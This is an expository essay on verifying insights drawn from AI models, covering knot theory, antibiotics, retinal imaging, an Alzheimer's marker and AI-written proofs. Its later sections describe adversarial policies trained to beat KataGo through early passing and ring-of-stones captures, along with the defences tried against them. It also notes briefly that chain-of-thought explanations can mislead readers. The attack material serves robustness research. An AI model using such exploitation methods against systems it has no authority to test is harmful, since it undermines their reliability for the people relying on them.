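In the grandmaster study, an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's moves. Scientists can often check a claim without using the model that suggested it, by proving the claim, growing bacteria or testing new patients.

### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Moving the loop around can change how it looks, so mathematicians compare knots using invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop moves. Some invariants measure the geometry of the space around the knot, which is hyperbolic for most knots. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number that carries information about four-dimensional space. Mathematicians knew of no link between the signature and hyperbolic geometry.

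In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) guessed that a knot's signature was linked to its geometry, and trained a small neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. The network predicted the signature correctly for 78% of knots it had not seen, against a baseline of 25%. Every error was exactly 2, the smallest possible because a knot's signature is always even.

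The team then asked which measurements mattered. For each measurement *x*ᵢ, they averaged its effect on the network's error *L* over all the knots in a dataset:

*r*ᵢ = average of |∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ|

Three measurements stood out, and all of them describe the same parallelogram. The space around the knot narrows toward it in a region called a cusp, whose boundary is a torus, the surface of a ring. Cutting the torus open gives the parallelogram. One side, μ, runs once around the strand of the knot, and the other, λ, runs once along its length. The three measurements were the length λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ, which is a complex number.

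A second network trained on only these three numbers did about as well as the first. This is better evidence than the attribution scores because it shows that the other measurements add almost nothing to the prediction. Suppressor variables, which can mislead a doctor, are not a problem here because a formula needs to include every quantity that improves the prediction.

The network supplied no formula. The mathematicians studied plots of the three numbers against the signature and defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

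slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ)/|μ|²

Here Re means the real part. The slope is 0 if the parallelogram is a rectangle and moves away from 0 as the parallelogram leans. For the knot 12a52, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51*i*, which gives a slope of about −18.6. The knot's signature is −8, so twice the signature is −16. A linear model that used only the slope also reached 78%, so the slope captured everything the network had learned.

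### The first conjecture was false

Davies and colleagues first conjectured that a knot's slope differs from twice its signature σ by at most a constant times its volume (a measure of the space around the knot), plus another constant. About 1.7 million knots from a census and a million random ones supported this. The mathematicians then tried to disprove the conjecture by constructing some 36,000 unusual knots from repeated braids, and found counterexamples.

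*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász et al., 2021) explains why the conjecture fails. Adding *q* full twists to three strands of a knot that run side by side in the same direction changes the slope by about −9*q*, but changes twice the signature by only about −8*q*. After 100 twists, the two differ by about 100, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. Random knots rarely look like this, so a larger random sample might have made the false conjecture more convincing.

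The theorem they proved instead adds a correction. There is a constant *c* such that, for every hyperbolic knot:

|2σ − slope| ≤ *c* × volume × (injectivity radius)⁻³

The injectivity radius is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path, as it does after many twists. A small radius makes the right side large, which allows for the drift. The network's attributions had ranked this radius among the next most relevant measurements, so they also helped with the repair.

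The mathematicians found the proof themselves. They showed how to build a surface that has the knot as its edge, follows the slope as closely as possible and is not too complicated. An older theorem by Gordon and Litherland gives a way to compute the signature from any such surface, which ties the signature to the slope. The size of *c* is still partly a guess. It must be at least 0.234 to fit the knots they examined, and they suggest that 0.3 may be enough.

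Anyone who can follow the proof can confirm the theorem without the network. People disagree more about how much the network contributed. TechTalks' *DeepMind's AI can untangle knots. But does it guide human intuition?* (2021) reports that some mathematicians and computer scientists called the work a breakthrough and others were sceptical. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that deep learning had a small role in the knot result and that conventional statistics would probably have sufficed. He may be right, since a plot of the signature against the real part of μ already shows a pattern. But somebody had to pick that plot out of many. The relation also isn't a straight line in any of the three numbers, so a simple regression on the original measurements could have missed its form.

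The same project produced a second result, about certain polynomials attached to pairs of permutations. A 40-year-old conjecture states that one can compute each polynomial from a graph of the permutations between the pair, even after erasing the labels. A network predicted the polynomials from unlabelled graphs fairly well. The researchers looked up the erased labels of the parts it relied on and found that one type of connection was unusually common. This led them to a way of splitting each graph in two and a formula for the polynomial. They proved the formula for one particular split, which requires the labels. After checking about three million graphs, they conjectured that other splits of the same kind also work. If true, this would prove the old conjecture, but the knot case shows that a pattern can hold in many examples and still be false.

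### Which part of a molecule kills bacteria?

Drug researchers have to test a molecule to know whether it works. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested 39,312 compounds on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes skin and blood infections, and on three types of human cell. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which process a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. The networks then predicted the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 more compounds.

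High scores alone don't show a chemist what the good candidates have in common, so for molecules with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, the researchers looked for a "rationale", a small part of the molecule that the network still rates highly by itself. They used the kind of tree search AlphaGo uses to choose moves. The search cuts away atoms and bonds, has the network score what remains, and continues from the most promising pieces. With invented numbers, a molecule of 25 atoms might score 0.8, one piece of 10 atoms 0.7, and every other piece of that size below 0.1, so the chemist would look at the piece that scored 0.7. If many promising molecules share that piece, they may form a structural class, a family of drugs built on the same core.

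A fragment can be unlike the complete molecules in the training data, so the network's score for it may be unreliable. LIME's greyed-out photographs have the same problem. The team dealt with this by testing 283 compounds in the laboratory, and active compounds were more common in the classes that the rationales had suggested. This comparison matters because ranking compounds without any explanation could also have produced some good candidates.

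Two compounds from one class looked most promising. They worked against MRSA, a form of the bacterium that resists common antibiotics. Each reduced the number of bacteria about tenfold in mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh. According to MIT News, Wong considers the evidence "pretty strong" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, the difference in charge and acidity across a bacterium's membrane that supplies it with energy. This explanation came from laboratory work, and the rationale only identified which part of the molecule to study.

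The discovery passed tests outside the model, but the same group made the prediction and ran the tests. The mouse results don't establish that the compounds are safe or effective in people. The researchers gave their findings to Phare Bio, a nonprofit that some of them helped start, for closer study of the compounds' chemistry and possible medical use.

### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

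A retinal photograph shows the back of the eye, including the blood vessels, the optic disc where the nerve leaves, and the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. Eye doctors had no method for telling a patient's sex from such a photograph. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) reported that a neural network could do so with an AUC of 0.97.

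Spurious features can produce results like this in medical images. With photographs of the iris, the coloured front of the eye, researchers found that mascara had made sex look easier to predict than it was. Retinal photographs are taken through the pupil and don't normally show lashes. Other teams also obtained the retinal result with different data. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained on 84,743 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large health study. The model had an AUC of 0.93 on further Biobank images and was right for 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye hospital. The signal is therefore real, though weaker in patients at a different site.

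Explaining it was harder. The heatmaps in the study by Poplin and colleagues highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and the area around the fovea, which are nearly all the visible structures in the picture. Clark and colleagues found that attributions for animal photographs resembled the output of a simple edge filter. The vessels and the rim of the disc are the sharpest edges in a retina, so a doctor can learn little from a heatmap that highlights them.

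Korot and colleagues had a better clue. In the hospital photographs, their model was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea. This suggests that the model uses the fovea, but diseased eyes may differ in other ways. For instance, the patients may be older or the pictures less clear.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) went furthest in turning heatmaps into testable claims. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, they used a network's heatmaps to list 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. They measured all 14 on separate images and found that nine were significant. They then measured those nine on a third set of images, where five were significant again. Male eyes had longer vessels, more vessel branches and branching points, vessels that covered more of one quarter of the retina, and a darker area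 around the optic disc.

The last step guards against chance findings. If none of the 14 differences were real, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one apparent finding about half the time (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%, if the tests were independent). The researchers also taught the features to 26 eye doctors, who had been no better than chance at judging sex from the images, and the doctors' performance improved significantly.

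Doctors did learn something from this network, and new images confirmed it, though only within the same study. The five differences may not account for the network's accuracy. A difference can be real on average but too small to classify most eyes, and the network may also combine many weak cues that nobody has identified. To test this, researchers could train a simple model on the five measurements alone, as the knot team did with its three, and compare its accuracy with the network's.

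### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire, a company that develops methods for examining the inside of neural networks, made a more ambitious claim about a model called Pleiades. Prima Mente developed the model and trained it on human DNA and its methylation, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* (2026) describes versions with up to seven billion parameters.

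Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente had built a classifier on top of Pleiades that used these fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease, with samples from 81 people, about half of them patients. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* investigates what the classifier relied on. Using probes, the researchers could read both the methylation and the length of a fragment from the model's activations. That didn't show which property the classifier used, so they split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and calculated each feature's effect on the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were closely related to fragment length. The researchers were surprised because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

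They then built a logistic regression without Pleiades. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data. They did the same for the two kinds of marker known from earlier studies, and tested each model on 25 people from another study.

| Features used | AUC on 25 new people | 95% interval |
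|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the older markers. The estimates are better for fragment length, but the intervals overlap widely. If 12 of the 25 people were patients and 13 were not, the AUC would be calculated from 156 pairs, each with one patient and one non-patient. Moving one patient's score from the top of the list to the bottom would then lower the AUC by 0.08.

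The cause of the difference is also uncertain. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect the disease or how the data were collected. For example, blood cells that burst during storage release long pieces of DNA. If clinics handled patients' samples differently from those of healthy people, fragment length would predict the diagnosis even if it reflected nothing about the brain. The researchers reduced this risk by ranking the regions within each person instead of comparing raw lengths. The second group of people also helps, but only if its samples didn't have the same problem. The classifier was no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which is evidence against a marker that appears in every brain disease, but doesn't address whether the Alzheimer's samples were handled differently.

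Goodfire describes the result more strongly in some places than in others. It calls the result an early proof of concept in its research article, but "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model on its *Life Sciences* page. On a page for customers, it says the markers are still "undergoing experimental validation". The last description fits the evidence best. By the standard of Orgad and colleagues, the Alzheimer's marker is concrete, since any laboratory could measure those 11 quantities, but it is still only a proposal.

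The explanation still helped scientists choose what to test. Cancer researchers already measured fragment length, so someone could have tried it for Alzheimer's without Pleiades, but it was one of many measurements they could have chosen.

### When the model writes the argument

In all these cases, people had to work out an idea from a model that gave only numbers. Newer systems can write an argument themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

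A reader can check a model's proof without trusting the model or knowing anything about its activations. If the steps are valid, the theorem is true, even if the model found the result in a different way. By contrast, a language model's explanation of its own answer, such as a chain of thought, can mislead readers if it omits what really produced the answer.

A good proof also teaches more than that a statement is true. A reader of the knot proof learns why the signature follows the slope, where the argument needs the injectivity radius, and how to build a kind of surface that may be useful in other problems. A computer-checked proof can consist of thousands of small steps with no visible plan, and a mathematician may learn as little from it as John Roycroft did from the endgame database.

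The computer's check also leaves something for people to verify. Lean confirms that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that it says what the manuscript claims. The knot theorem shows how easily the two can come apart:

- There is a constant *c* such that the inequality holds for every hyperbolic knot.
- For every hyperbolic knot, there is a constant *c* such that the inequality holds.

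The first version is the theorem, while the second is trivial because one can choose a large enough *c* for each knot. Lean would accept a proof of either, so a mathematician has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, though not every step of the proof. Someone also has to find out whether the result is new and important.

When a manuscript has no formal proof, people also have to check its argument. OpenAI warns that these results could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). They are best treated as proposals until specialists have read them.

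Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic credited its language model Claude with a part in a discovery about enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A research group in Copenhagen disputed how much of the discovery was Claude's. The group said it had studied the enzyme system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

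Laboratory experiments can establish what the enzymes do, and other laboratories can repeat them, but they can't show who had the idea. A written argument from Claude can't show this either, because a model that was given the key finding can produce the same persuasive reasoning as one that worked it out. A record of everything the researchers gave Claude would help. Researchers could also run a test like Pfungst's with Hans, giving the same model only what was public before the Copenhagen group shared its work and checking whether it proposes the enzyme system again. They would need to make sure that the model's training data didn't include the finding.

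## When a model disagrees with experts, how can one tell an error from a discovery?

An explanation can show an expert which features a model relies on, but not whether the model is right to rely on them, because that depends on the patients, bacteria or chess positions themselves. When a feature is unfamiliar, people tend to judge it by how much it surprises them. A doctor may dismiss it as an error, while an admirer of a strong program may welcome it as an insight.

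Both faults and discoveries surprise experts, so surprise can't decide between them. Bayes' rule, which calculates how evidence changes the odds of a claim, makes this exact:

odds of a discovery afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if it is a discovery / chance of the evidence if it is a fault)

Suppose a medical model uses some features that no textbook mentions, and one in ten of these is a discovery while the rest are faults. If 90% of the discoveries and 90% of the faults would surprise a doctor, the doctor's surprise doesn't help tell them apart, and the odds of a discovery stay at 1 to 9. A test helps only if discoveries and faults pass it at different rates. If 80% of discoveries pass and only 10% of faults do, a pass multiplies the odds by 8, which raises the probability of a discovery from 10% to 47%. Passing a second test of the same quality would raise it to 88%,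 but only if that test doesn't miss the same faults.

The reason experts are surprised can still help tell an error from a discovery. Doctors objected when the pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low risk, because they knew from treating such patients that asthma is dangerous. That knowledge came from outside the model's records and contradicted its prediction. Eye doctors were surprised that a network could tell a person's sex from an image of the retina, but they knew nothing that contradicted it, so their surprise was not evidence against the network.

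### What each test can settle

| Test | Fault it can expose | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the suspected correlation is broken | A rule that depends on that correlation | A rule that depends on another correlation, still intact |
| Changing the feature | An explanation that names a feature the model doesn't use | A feature that the model uses but shouldn't |
| Teaching the feature to another learner | A quirk of one model | An error that both learners make |
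| A causal mechanism | A feature whose supposed effect doesn't occur | A convincing story that nobody has tested |
| A physical experiment or a proof | A false claim about the world | A true claim that doesn't cover the case at hand |

Researchers can sometimes expose a shortcut by removing information that the task requires, without needing an expert to judge whether a feature looks odd. Lee and colleagues describe datasets for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answered correctly when they saw only one of the two sentences, so they could not have been reasoning about how the sentences relate. A drop in accuracy on new data is harder to interpret. It can mean that the feature was spurious, or that a real feature is harder to measure in the new data, for example because the photographs are less clear.

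Changing a feature can show whether a model uses it, but not whether the model is right about the world. If someone deleted "asthma" from a patient's record, the pneumonia model's risk estimate would rise. That would prove that the model uses asthma, but to learn whether asthma protects patients, a researcher would have to compare patients with and without asthma who receive the same care. Lee and colleagues describe further problems with interventions inside a network. Changing one internal feature can affect several behaviours, the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features can produce the same effect. An experimenter who gets the expected result may therefore still be wrong about the cause.

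Teaching a feature to another learner is convincing evidence of a discovery only if the learner's success is measured independently of the model that taught it. A second network trained on the same X-rays could learn to use the same metal token. The grandmasters' answers had a related weakness because the researchers scored them by agreement with AlphaZero. Games won or patients correctly diagnosed would be better measures.

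The mechanism behind a correlation can show that the correlation is real but that acting on it would be a mistake. Intensive care explains the asthma pattern in this way. But a mechanism that makes no new prediction only fits what people already know. Lee and colleagues ask for claims about models that a test could prove wrong, that hold up when researchers repeat the work, and that predict what a model will do on new inputs, a standard that also suits claims about the world.

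A proof settles its claim completely, as with the knot theorem, and an experiment can come close. But a proof covers only the statement proved, and an experiment on mice doesn't show what a drug does in people. Some experiments would also be unethical, such as sending asthma patients home at random to see how many die.

### Why games are easier than medicine

The rules of a game don't change, every game ends with a result that both sides accept, and players can return to the same position and try the other move. They would need about 9,800 games with each move to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 52% and a 50% win rate at the 5% significance level. According to KataGo's statistics page, volunteers' computers produced 132,971 training games for the engine in one week, so 19,600 games would take about a day at that rate.

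A medical trial can detect a difference of two percentage points with fewer cases. Detecting a fall in the death rate from 11% to 9% would take about 3,500 patients in each of two groups. But doctors would have to find those patients, get their consent and wait for the outcomes, which can take years for a slow disease. They also can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. If researchers use old records instead, earlier doctors have already chosen each patient's treatment, and the records don't show how those patients would have fared with another.

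A result in a game holds only under that game's rules, so the nudging in Pinball was a discovery only about the software. Results also depend on the opponent. If an engine plays both sides and misjudges a certain kind of position, neither side will exploit the mistake, and even a million games may not reveal it.

### The ring of stones

This happened to KataGo, the engine that researchers used to rate professionals' moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than itself, and learned only from its own moves, not KataGo's. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but didn't use its weights directly. They started with an early, weak version of KataGo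 and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then blocked KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games, and the team trained a new one against the corrected program.

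The new adversary found a weakness in KataGo's judgement of the board. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how the adversary first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and eventually captures it. KataGo has many chances to save its stones, but for most of the game it typically predicts with over 99% confidence that it will win. Often it detects the danger only one move before the capture.

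Wang and colleagues measured KataGo's search in visits, the number of positions it examines before each move. They estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer. With so few games, the true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

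The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. So it had found an error in KataGo rather than a better way to play Go. The capture of KataGo's stones under the rules of the game proved that this was an error.

An explanation of KataGo's internal workings would not have been enough to prove that it evaluates rings wrongly. Wang and colleagues compared its activations in a position with a ring and in one where changing a single stone broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in a few parts of layer 26. This comparison alone could show that KataGo treats rings specially, but a network that evaluated rings better than people do might show the same difference.

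One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before the game starts. A human professional with that advantage would be almost certain to beat any opponent. Other players have since used the attack against several other strong Go programs. People therefore learned a strategy from a program that had found an error in another program. The strategy is useful for beating Go programs and for knowing when to distrust their analysis, but not for beating people, who can see that the ring is in danger.

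### Three years of defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won again with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

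The table shows how often newly trained attackers won with rings. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, gives the figures for December 2023 at both search settings.

| Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence against rings | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence against rings | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
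| KataGo in May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows differ in attacker as well as defence, so KataGo didn't necessarily get worse between December 2023 and May 2024. But all the defences left it with an error that a human amateur would avoid. Another attacker found a different fault in the December 2023 version, which gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. That attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

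Each defence worked against the attacks KataGo had trained on but failed against new variations that look much like the old ones to people. KataGo's creator, David Wu, had suggested that convolutional networks use a local method to judge whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. A method that passes information from each stone to its neighbours might, for example, count the same empty points twice as the information travels around a ring. The vision transformer also lost, so convolution can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program whose only opponent chooses moves the same way is unlikely to explore such positions.

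A later design reduced the problem without clearly solving it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Their measure of the attack's success fell from 70.44% to 23.91%, but they tested the network on 24 existing games with the original adversary. KataGo's first defence also did well against that adversary, so a fair comparison would require training an attacker against the new network.

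KataGo has changed since the attacks of 2024. Its update log lists a very strong new network from April 2026, and AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports that KataGo has released networks based on transformers. The log contains nothing about circular groups. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview by Go Magic, lists them among the things Go programs still have trouble with. It is therefore unclear whether the newest networks can resist a freshly trained attacker, and their greater strength in ordinary games doesn't show that they can.

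A program's strength in ordinary games is weak evidence of how well it handles rings, because rings seldom matter in those games. If rings decided one game in 5,000, a program that lost every such game would lower its win rate by at most 0.02 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. But an opponent who knew about the weakness could create a ring in almost every game.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports, but he received two handicap stones. He won the last game by concentrating on territory. Before the match he said that beating such a program on even terms was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). Pelrine, using the ring instead of ordinary play, could give a KataGo bot nine handicap stones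 and still win.

### Rejecting a discovery or deferring to an error

If experts could veto every feature that looked wrong to them, they would reject discoveries too, and might have rejected move 37. A wrong rejection is also hard to notice, because people who don't act on an idea don't collect the results that might support it.

Hospitals can reduce this risk by running a silent trial, in which they record a model's predictions without acting on them and compare them with what happens to the patients. This would help test whether an unfamiliar sign of disease is real. But it would not have exposed the asthma fault, because a silent trial tests predictions under the usual care, not the effects of changing that care because of the model.

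If a strong system has usually been right when people disagreed with it, there is good reason to defer to it in similar cases. An amateur who prefers a different move to KataGo's in an ordinary Go position should therefore assume that KataGo is right. But this reasoning doesn't apply to cases unlike those in the system's record, such as a Go position that an opponent has built to make KataGo err, or a decision to send patients home when the records of similar patients all come from intensive care.

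People who defer to an estimate also need to know what it measures. In the first game of his match, Shin's estimated chance of winning briefly exceeded 99%, and then he made a serious mistake and lost. Such an estimate can be reasonable for a program that plays on without errors but much too high for a person.

A second system is a weaker check than it seems if it learned in the same way as the first. The original adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should not win any games against such programs. If these programs agreed that a ring of stones was safe, their agreement would therefore be only weak evidence.

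How much evidence people need before acting on a possible discovery depends on the harm *h* of acting if it is false and the benefit *b* of acting if it is true. Acting is worthwhile when the probability that the discovery is true is above *h*/(*h* + *b*). A Go player who tries a strange move in a practice game has about as much to gain as to lose, so 50% is enough. If a hospital's possible harm is nine times the possible benefit, it needs 90%. A feature that has passed two tests and reached 88%, as in the earlier example, is good enough for the Go player to try, but the hospital should keep testing it.
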